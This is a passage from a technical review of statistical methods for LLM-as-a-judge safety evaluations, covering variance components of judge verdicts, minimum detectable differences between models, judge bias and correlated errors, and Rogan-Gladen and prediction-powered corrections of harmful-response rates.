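In Messing's simulation, coverage declined in the same way, from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. When the simulated evaluator averaged over three wordings and modelled their variance, coverage stayed near 52%. Adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended 95%. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not typical values, because Messing set the wording, judge and temperature components to equal sizes to give each a visible effect. With actual judge scores for responses from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons.

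### Measurements on AILuminate

Messing applied the method to 36 prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Four models answered each prompt, which gave 141 items after three exclusions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged every item eight times at every combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, the item×judge interaction accounts for 43.9% of the variance in a single verdict, and wording and temperature account for less than 5% each. A revised version instead divides the variance of the mean. The table compares the two breakdowns. It omits severity from the single-verdict figures, which slightly raises the interaction's share.

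| Component | Share of variance in one verdict | Share of variance in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Item×judge | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Run noise and other remainder | 28.5% | under 1% |
| Items within a hazard category | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Judge severity | left out | 43.8% |
| Wording×judge | at most 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Wording | at most 1.2% | under 0.5% |

The item×judge interaction accounts for 43.9% of the variance in a single verdict, and judge severity accounts for 43.8% of the variance in the mean. These figures are similar only by coincidence. Severity accounts for less than 1% of the variance in a single verdict. Its share of the variance in the mean is much larger because averaging divides the severity variance by only 3, the number of judges, but divides the interaction variance by 423, the number of item-judge combinations.

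The two versions also lead to different advice. The April version leaves severity out of the decision study and gets a standard error of 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of 91.4% to 97.0% for the share of safe responses. In that version, doubling the items would cut the variance by 38.7%, more than any other single change. The revised version includes severity, which makes averaging over several judges the most effective change. Doubling the items would then cut the variance by only about 22%.

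The revised version also compares designs by cost. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each lowers the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design of five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions costs 120 times as much as the simplest one, but reduces the error by only another 5%. For the same money, an evaluator could use fewer items and more judges and reduce the standard error by 9%.

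To test the intervals, Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature as a separate evaluation. The ordinary 95% interval contained the average over all combinations in 36 evaluations (80%), and the full interval contained it in 42 (93%). All 45 evaluations and the average used the same 141 items, so the choice of items could not cause a miss. If each evaluation had used new items, the ordinary interval would probably have contained the average less than 80% of the time.

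Adding judges helps only if their average is meaningful. In the ideology data, Messing had the same three judges choose one response from each pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose response A in 5 to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22 to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 to 71%. Their average of 34% is at the top of GPT-4o's range and outside the other two. Messing left these data out of the coverage test for this reason and recommends finding out what is wrong with the scoring instead of widening the interval.

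Averaging also can't remove an error that all the judges share. *Knowledge without Wisdom* applied a crossed decomposition to the gap between language models' ratings of school lessons and the pupils' later progress. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining several models worsened the match with pupils' progress.

### How stable the shares are

The 141 items are mostly groups of four responses to the same prompt. The formula does not account for this clustering, so the true standard error may be larger. The decomposition also has no term for a judge that favours a particular tested model, so it can't give the error in a comparison between models.

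The high share of safe responses, about 94%, is also a problem for the ordinary linear model that Messing fits to the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Messing considers this model adequate when the rate is between 30% and 70%, and the simulations that support the method did not test rates above 90%. As a check, Messing fitted a logistic model, which works with log-odds instead of probabilities, and the item×judge share rose to 87.0%.

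The logistic model gives the item×judge interaction about twice the share of variance that the linear model does, but this doesn't mean the judges disagree twice as much. Judges almost always repeat their own verdict on the same item, so their probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where the log-odds scale stretches out differences. A logistic model fixes the noise variance at π²/3, or about 3.3, which was 1.8% of the total here. The item×judge variance must then be about 159, a standard deviation of 12.6 in log-odds, and log-odds of 12.6 correspond to a probability of 99.9997%. The logistic result confirms that the interaction is the largest component, but the linear figure is more useful for predicting the error in a rate.

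Messing also checked whether the interaction came from mixing strong and weak judges. Three sets of judges scored the same 24 items under three wordings, at three temperatures, five times each.

| Judges | Item×judge | Items within a category | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.8% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 17.2% | 4.0% |
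| GPT-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.3% | 46.9% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the judges in both this check and the main experiment, but their item×judge share was 23.8% in the check and 43.9% in the main experiment. The check used 24 items instead of 141, with fewer wordings and repetitions. The number of items probably matters most. If 6% of verdicts are "unsafe", 24 items contain the equivalent of only one or two unsafe responses. A response that all three judges call unsafe adds to the item component, while one they disagree on adds to the item×judge interaction, so replacing a single item could change the shares a great deal.

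Messing concludes from the 60.6% that the stronger closed models disagree more about which items are safe, but the percentages alone don't establish this, because each is a share of a different total. If the total variance for the closed models was less than 39% of the total for the original judges, their item×judge variance was smaller. The check still makes it unlikely that the interaction comes only from mixing judges of different ability, since the interaction was substantial in all three sets.

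### Large wording effects in Zhang, small ones in Messing

Zhang found that rewording the judge's instructions moved one model's harmful-response rate by up to 24 points, but wording accounts for very little of the variance in Messing's results. Much of this contrast arises because Zhang reports a range of rates and Messing reports shares of variance. DeepSeek V3's average rate in Zhang's data was 26%, so a single verdict had a variance of about 1,930 squared points. The standard deviation between wordings was 8.8 points, which gives a variance of 77. That is 4% of the variance of a single verdict, so even Zhang's most striking result would be a small component by Messing's measure.

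By Messing's figures, wording and its interaction with the judge together account for at most 1.2% of the variance in a verdict. At a safe rate of 94.2%, the total variance is 546 squared points, so for an evaluator with one judge, the wording could add a standard deviation of up to √(0.012 × 546) = 2.6 points. This is large relative to a harmful-response rate of about 6%. The revised version's "under 0.5%" does not reflect this effect, because it describes a mean over five wordings and leaves out the effect of a wording on particular judges. In an evaluation with one judge and one wording, the wording×judge interaction would account for roughly 45% of the variance.

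Messing pooled the responses of four tested models, so the fairest comparison is with Zhang's average over six models, which has a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the 12 instructions. The two studies therefore differ by less than a factor of two at Messing's upper limit.

Copyright could account for all the remaining difference. It made up a quarter of Zhang's requests, and outside it, the range of at most about 3.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point. AILuminate has 12 hazard categories, so each would make up about 8% of Messing's 36 prompts if they were spread evenly.

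Messing's wordings were also more alike than Zhang's, which differed in structure as well as phrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased one instruction for Messing, and every version had to keep the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. Messing acknowledges that machine paraphrases may resemble one another more than instructions from different researchers would, which would make the wording component too small.

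Low rates also can vary less. In Zhang's data, harmful-response rates varied least across wordings for the two models that averaged below 5%. Messing's data had a similarly low rate of about 6%.

An evaluator therefore can't borrow an estimate of the wording component from either study. A pilot should use the evaluation's own items, including any category with a vague definition of harm, and instructions that several people wrote independently. The result is easier to use as a standard deviation in percentage points than as a share of variance, because a component that is only 1% of a verdict's variance can move a 6% rate by 2 or 3 points.

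## How small a difference between two models can be detected

When a developer compares a new model with its predecessor to see which is safer, the object of measurement is the tested model, and a judge's tendency to favour some models over others counts as error. Messing's variance components do not include this error.

Anand estimated the size of this error from about 350,000 judge scores. The prompts came from general quality benchmarks, not safety tests, so the error may be a different size for harmful-response rates, although the same algebra applies.

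### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose two models answer the same prompts and the same judges score both. Each score is again a sum of effects, now including one for the tested model. The item, judge and item×judge effects are the same for both models, so they cancel in the difference between the two averages. But if a judge scores only model A 1 point too high, the difference is 1 point too large.

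Only the terms that involve the tested model remain. For nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs, the error variance of one model's average is

V = σ²(model×item)/nᵢ + σ²(model×judge)/nⱼ + σ²(model×item×judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(run)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

Both models have an error of this size, so the variance of their difference is 2V. The smallest observed gap that is significant at the 5% level is therefore

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2V)

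The generalizability coefficient is this design's version of a reliability coefficient. It is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from true differences between models:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + V)

With one judge, adding items shrinks every term of V except σ²(model×judge). The coefficient rises towards

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model×judge))

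and can't exceed it however many items the evaluator adds. This limit is the single-judge ceiling. The detectable difference has a matching floor of 1.96 × √(2σ²(model×judge)).

### The measured ceilings

Anand's nine judges scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses came from 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations. Three of the four sets of items came from public benchmarks. Anand built the fourth by keeping prompts on which systems' scores differed widely, and tested it on a slightly different group of systems.

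The table gives the detectable difference for 30 items, one judge and one run, estimated from all nine judges. It also gives the single-judge ceiling for all nine judges and for the six current ones. Finally, it gives the number of judges needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional target, with 30 items and three runs.

| Item set | Detectable difference | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, from nine | Judges needed, from six |
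|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened items | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The usual error calculation leaves out much of this. Resampling only the items, as a careful evaluator with one judge might, gave margins of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

### Two models under one judge and under three

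The MT-Bench results for nine judges illustrate the formula. The variance was 0.044 for models, 0.286 for model×item and 0.267 for model×item×judge. The published ceiling implies a variance of about 0.029 for model×judge, and the detectable difference implies about 0.12 for run noise.

Suppose model A averages 3.95 and model B averages 3.50, a gap of 0.45 points. With one judge, 30 items and one run, V is 0.286/30 + 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.12/30 = 0.052, and the detectable difference is 1.96 × √0.104 = 0.63. The gap could be noise. Other designs give these results:

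| Items | Judges | Scores per model | Detectable difference | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

With one judge, no number of items could establish a gap of 0.45 points, but with three judges, 30 items could. The number of items still matters when there are several judges. MT-Bench needs 25 judges for a coefficient of 0.8 largely because the design has only 30 items, and adding judges does not reduce the model×item error. With 100 items and the same variance components, about four judges would be enough. Anand's advice to add judges before items therefore applies to adding a second or third judge, but not a twentieth.

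Calling a gap of 0.63 "detectable" is also generous, because if the true gap is exactly 0.63, the observed gap will fall below 0.63 about half the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) defines the detectable gap more strictly, as the true gap that a study would find significant 80% of the time. This definition raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which raises the detectable gaps from 0.63 to 0.90 and from 0.43 to 0.61.

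### Are published improvements too small to detect?

Anand collected 60 published improvements in judge scores and converted them to the 0 to 5 scale. The median was 0.28 points, less than half the smallest detectable difference in the first table. Most came from benchmarks that Anand had not measured, so the closest comparison is with the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below 0.54, the detectable difference with one judge and all 80 MT-Bench items.

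This threshold applies when the evaluator treats judges as a random facet. If the evaluator treats the judge as fixed, the model×judge term drops out, and the MT-Bench components give a detectable difference of about 0.25 points with 80 items. The median improvement would still be smaller than that, but some of the larger ones might reach it.

The threshold may also be too high for two versions of the same model. Anand's components come from systems ranging from 2024 models to current ones. A judge that favors one version's style will probably favor the next version's too, and a bias shared by both versions cancels out of the difference between their scores. A developer could check this by measuring the model×judge variance across its own successive versions.

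Closely matched models are harder to rank. Adjacent models in Anand's true top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average, and one judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time.

### Why the choice of judges matters so much

On the same responses, MT-Bench's ceiling is 0.600 with nine judges and 0.798 with six. To study how judges differ, Anand added three judges to the six current models: a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through another provider. Dropping only the older judge raised the ceiling to 0.649, and dropping only the weak one raised it to 0.691.

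A judge that misreads difficult responses will rank the tested models differently from the other judges, which adds to the model×judge variance. With nine judges, this variance, calculated from the ceilings, was about 67% as large as the variance between models, but with six it was 25%. Anand treats the six-judge result as the main one because few evaluators would choose the other three judges today. An evaluator should decide which judges are acceptable before seeing the scores, because dropping those that disagree would raise the coefficient without making the remaining judges more accurate.

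The ceiling also depends on what counts as a tested model. MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404 if each model's three prompt configurations count as variations of one system instead of three separate systems.

The judge's instructions also affect the ceiling. Anand compared a general instruction to score from 0 to 5 with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1 to 10 scale and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched material with eight judges, the ceiling was 0.623 with the general instruction and 0.798 with MT-Bench's. The six current judges also have a ceiling of 0.798, but this is a coincidence. Safety evaluators usually have no reference answers to supply, so they may see a smaller gain.

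Human raters have the same problem. On a set of rated summaries, Anand found that the rater×system variance was 7 to 13% of the variance between systems for language model judges, 34% for experts and 67% for crowd workers.

### Asking which response is better

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, showing them each pair in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000).

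Part of this rise may come from the smaller set of judges and systems, only 11 of which had complete data. The systems' win rates also ranged from 10% to 87%, and a wide spread raises any reliability coefficient. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, still well above the pointwise results.

Small differences between two models can be undetectable even when the ceiling is high. The model×judge variance was 0.0011, so with one judge the smallest detectable difference can't fall below 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 percentage points of win rate, however many items there are. The median of 53 published win-rate improvements was 7.0 points, which is below this limit.

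Systems also won 8.6 percentage points more often, on average, when their response was shown first than when it was shown second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it does not cancel out when every system's response is shown first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the average shift.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders also loses any real preference on pairs where the winner changes with the order, because each of those pairs becomes a tie. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models compare pairs of responses in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks the same response with probability p in either order gives different verdicts with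 probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

Pointwise judging also has position effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the instruction's list. The advantage of pairwise judging for ranking is uncertain. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparisons did better than absolute ratings because of where the ratings fell on the scale, not because the comparisons ordered the papers better.

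For safety, the larger limitation is that a win rate does not measure how often a model responds harmfully. A judge forced to choose will name a winner even if both models give dangerous instructions, or if both refuse, in which case it may pick the more polite refusal. Pairwise judging can support the claim that model A is safer than model B, but not that A's harmful-response rate is below 1%.

### Judges that share their mistakes

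Anand tested five open-weight judges and found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each used the scale. If an evaluator tries to reduce the model×judge error by using three judges from one family, those judges may therefore share a bias that a judge from another family would reveal.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. This bias is easy to mismeasure, because a judge may prefer its own family's responses because they are better. Awuni and colleagues avoided the problem by holding the tested family constant and comparing judges. Responses from Qwen models received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. All four families received more support from their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although no judge assessed its own responses.

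Excluding related judges would still leave most of the error, because favouritism towards a judge's own responses explained only 0.8 to 4.8% of Anand's model×judge variance.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' verdicts with trusted labels and measured how strongly their errors correlated. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

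n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on general preferences and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth 2.2 independent judges on a language-reasoning test. At that study's correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited panel would be worth no more than 1/0.391 = 2.6.

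The effective number should not replace nⱼ in the formula for V, because it describes errors on individual items relative to trusted labels, while σ²(model×judge) covers only differences between judges in which models they favor. Anand confirmed that averaging two or three judges divides this variance by about two or three, as expected. But if every judge overrates model A, the analysis counts the shared error as part of A's true score.

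In Anand's data on rated summaries, using more items and judges made the ranking much more repeatable but only somewhat closer to the experts' ranking. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959 and the rank correlation with expert scores from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Choosing items that separate the models

Many test items do not help show which model is better. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), twelve models answered 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. All twelve got 143 questions right and all twelve got another 5 wrong, so 36.5% of the questions did not separate any models. One third of the questions supplied 69% of the test's power to separate models.

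Screening items to keep those on which models differ most raises σ²(model), the numerator of the coefficient. Anand screened 71 prompts with a judge outside the main panel, kept 38, and used 30 in the main study. The variance between models was 0.456, compared with 0.044 on MT-Bench. The interactions also grew, because the ranking of models tends to vary more across prompts that separate them.

This explains why the screened set has both the largest detectable difference in the first table and a fairly high ceiling. Its scores are more spread out, so one point is a smaller fraction of the spread. Measured in standard deviations between systems, its detectable difference is 1.77, which is better than MT-Bench's 2.67 but worse than Arena-Hard's 1.57.

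In a safety test, screening would remove the requests that every model refuses. Those requests don't help rank the models, but they are evidence that the models refuse. Without them, the harmful-response rate would be higher and would no longer describe the original set of requests. An evaluator can compare models on the remaining requests and estimate each model's rate on the full set.

### From quality scores to harmful-response rates

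The formula for V applies to harmful-response rates because a rate is an average of zeros and ones. In the first section's example, two models had rates near 6% on the same 400 items, and the standard error of their difference was 1.2 points. If the model×judge standard deviation were 2 points (an invented figure), the standard error with one judge would be √(1.2² + 2 × 2²) = 3.1 points, and the detectable difference would rise from 2.4 to 6.0 points. With three judges, the detectable difference would be about 4.0 points if the item error stayed the same.

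The size of the model×judge term in safety tests is unknown, and the evidence is mixed. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, found that its three judges differed mainly in strictness, which cancels when two models are compared. But in *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous capabilities, GPT-4o-mini scored responses from GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average on harm, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other model families. The main judge's ranking of 12 models on harm correlated at only 0.776 with the ranking from a panel of five.

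*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, estimated how much judges favour models from their own family, after allowing for each judge's strictness and each tested model's overall failure rate. The log-odds of a judge marking a response unacceptable were 0.35 lower if the response came from its own family. This would lower a 30% failure rate to about 23%, or a 6% rate to 4.3%. The order of the models stayed largely the same, because their failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 58.0%. A bias of this size could still reverse the order of two models with rates of 5% and 6%.

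The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect some tested models' rates more than others. In Zhang's published rates for six models under 12 instructions, this model×wording interaction has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, which includes some rerun noise. The smallest detectable difference would be at least 10 points with one wording and 6 points with three. The 3.6 points is an average, and pairs of models differ widely because rates near zero barely changed across wordings. The gap between Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, so the smallest detectable difference for that pair is about 4 points.

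To measure the missing term, an evaluator needs several tested models with similar rates, the same prompts for all of them, and several judges that score every response. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression with a separate term for each combination of judge and tested model, and demonstrates it on simulated data. A small study gives only a rough estimate. With six tested models and three judges, the 95% interval for the model×judge standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, assuming normally distributed effects and enough items to make the other errors negligible.

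## Correcting for a judge that errs in one direction

Evaluators need gold labels to detect an error that all the judges share, such as classifying the same kind of cautious answer as harmful. They can use a calibration set, in which each response has both a gold label and a judge verdict, to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the harmful-response rate.

### From the judged rate back to the true rate

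Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, given in the first section, relates the expected judged rate p to the true rate r:

p = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

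Suppose a model's true harmful-response rate is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Among 2,000 responses, 40 are harmful, and the judge flags 36 of them. It also flags 3% of the 1,960 harmless responses, or about 59. The total is 95 flagged responses, a rate of 4.7%, which is more than twice the true rate. The ordinary 95% interval, from 3.8% to 5.7%, excludes the true rate. The correction gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02.

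Even a model that never responded harmfully would get a rate of about 3% from this judge. The bias does not always run upwards, though. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it changes direction where false alarms and missed cases balance, at a true rate of

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this judge, that is 0.03/0.13, or 23%. The judge overstates any lower rate and understates any higher one.

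### Uncertainty in the error rates

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty: the test responses and the calibration set. With n test responses and a calibration set of m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses, the squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + r² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

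Lee and colleagues build their 95% interval from this formula. To adjust for small samples, they add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, and about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the test set. Without these additions, a calibration set with no false alarms would imply that the judge never raises any. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut the interval off at 0 and 100%.

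The table applies the formula and the interval to the example, assuming that the calibration set happens to show the judge's exact error rates.

| Harmful labels | Harmless labels | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 0 to 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 0 to 5.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 3.6% |

If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.5 points. All three intervals contain the true rate, but the first two are too wide to distinguish a model with no harmful responses from one whose responses are harmful 5% of the time.

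In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except near the rate where false positives and false negatives cancel.

### Why specificity matters most when harm is rare

Adding 900 examples labeled harmful to the calibration set barely changed the standard error, while adding 900 labeled harmless cut it by more than half. At a true rate of 2%, the formula multiplies the variance of the specificity estimate by 0.98² and that of the sensitivity estimate by 0.02², so the specificity variance gets about 2,400 times as much weight. A one-point error in the estimated specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.1 points, compared with 0.02 points for the same error in sensitivity.

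This judge raises an average of three false alarms in a calibration set of 100 harmless responses. If the evaluator finds only one, the corrected rate is 4.2%, but if the evaluator finds five, it is −0.3%, which is impossible. Nearly one in five such sets will contain at least five false alarms.

Lee and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed number of labels between harmless and harmful responses in a ratio of about (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)), which is 11 to 1 in the example. With 200 labels, about 183 would go to harmless responses, which lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.5 points. The rule requires rough error rates, which they suggest estimating from a pilot of about ten responses with each label. That is probably too few for a safety judge, because the judge would raise no false alarms on ten harmless responses about 74% of the time.

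### When the judge adds nothing

People who have labelled a random sample of responses can also calculate the harmful-response rate directly from their labels. With 200 labels and a true rate of 2%, this works better than correcting the judge with 100 harmful and 100 harmless labels, because the standard error is half as large (1.0 percentage point).

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a true rate of 2%, the condition requires a specificity of about 98.6%, even with unlimited judged responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

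The same trade-off appears when an evaluator wants a yes-or-no answer. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while keeping the risk of passing a model at or above the limit to about 5%. If the limit is 5%, a model exactly at the limit would get a judged rate of 7.35% from the example's judge. To pass, a model must score below that figure by 1.645 standard errors, which include the error from calibration. With 100 harmless labels, the pass mark is 4.5%, so the example model fails with its judged rate of 4.7%, although its true rate is well within the limit. With 1,000 harmless labels, the pass mark rises to 6.0% and the model passes.

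Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation can be imprecise when failures are rare. They also require evaluators to choose the judge on data separate from the calibration set, because picking the judge that looks best on that set would make its error rates look too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average excess on that sample from the judged rate:

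corrected rate = judged rate on the test set − (judged rate − labelled rate on the calibration set)

In a random sample of 1,000 responses from the example, the labeled rate would be 2.0% and the judged rate 4.74%. Subtracting the 2.74-point excess from the judged rate on the test set gives 2.0%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the labelled rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judged rates on the two sets:

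corrected rate = labelled rate + λ × (judged rate on the test set − judged rate on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. In the example, that λ is about 0.25 with 1,000 labels, because only 38% of the responses that the judge flags are harmful.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The next table applies them to the 2,000 judged responses plus a separate random sample that people have labelled, and shows the standard errors in percentage points.

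| Method | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| PPI | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| PPI++ | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Only PPI++ gives a better estimate than the human labels alone, and the improvement is modest. With 200 human labels, adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts helps about as much as adding 85 more human labels.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equally precise. No method that makes the same assumptions can improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. Chen and colleagues also had two judges predict people's votes between pairs of models, with about 40 to 50 votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

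In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in return for less variance. They estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within bounds taken from the labelled data. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest where labels were scarce.

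### Calibration sets that differ from the test set

The proof in favour of PPI assumes that the calibration and test responses come from the same population. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen because they expect this assumption to fail. Evaluators often collect a calibration set once, deliberately include plenty of errors, and reuse it for later tests.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 harmful responses and 100 harmless ones. The judge flags 90 of the harmful responses and 3 of the harmless ones, so the judged rate is 46.5% and the labelled rate is 50%. PPI would add the 3.5-point difference to the test result, raising it from 4.7% to 8.2%, about four times the true rate of 2%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 2%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

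The two groups disagree more about how evaluators obtain their labels than about statistics. PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from a fresh random sample of the tested model's responses. If the share of harmful responses in the calibration set differs from that in the tested model's responses, ordinary PPI and PPI++ are biased, and Rogan-Gladen is correct only if the judge's error rates are the same on both. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) deliberately overrepresented unsafe outcomes in its 185 human-labelled responses, so an evaluator would have to reweight them to apply PPI.

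Selecting responses for human review by the judge's verdict causes a different problem. If people read all 95 flagged responses in the example and 105 of the others, they would find about 36 harmful responses, nearly all of them flagged, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 99%. Its specificity would appear to be only 64%, because flagged responses make up almost half of the sample. Putting these figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative rate.

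The labels are still useful if the evaluator weights each group by its share of the full test set. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) sampled this way because harm was rare in its data, taking 200 suspected positives and 1,000 likely negatives per category and reweighting the results. In the example, weighting the 200 labels would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.0 for 200 random labels. The 0.5 figure understates the uncertainty about missed harm. The 105 unflagged responses in the sample would usually contain no harmful ones, and finding none is compatible with a harmful share of up to 2.8% among all unflagged responses.

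### A shared correction that reversed a comparison

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The example judge has a J of 0.87, so a one-point error in the judged rate becomes 1.15 points after correction. With a J of 0.1, the same error would become 10 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what this does to comparisons between models. To save labels, an evaluator may calibrate the judge on one model's responses and apply the same error rates to another's. The corrected difference is then simply

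difference = (judged rate of A − judged rate of B) / J

Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of the difference. If the judge scores the wrong model higher, the shared correction increases that model's lead.

This happened on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so the true accuracy was known. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The shared calibration used labels only for Qwen's answers.

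The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals. In each column a different judge assessed the same answers.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
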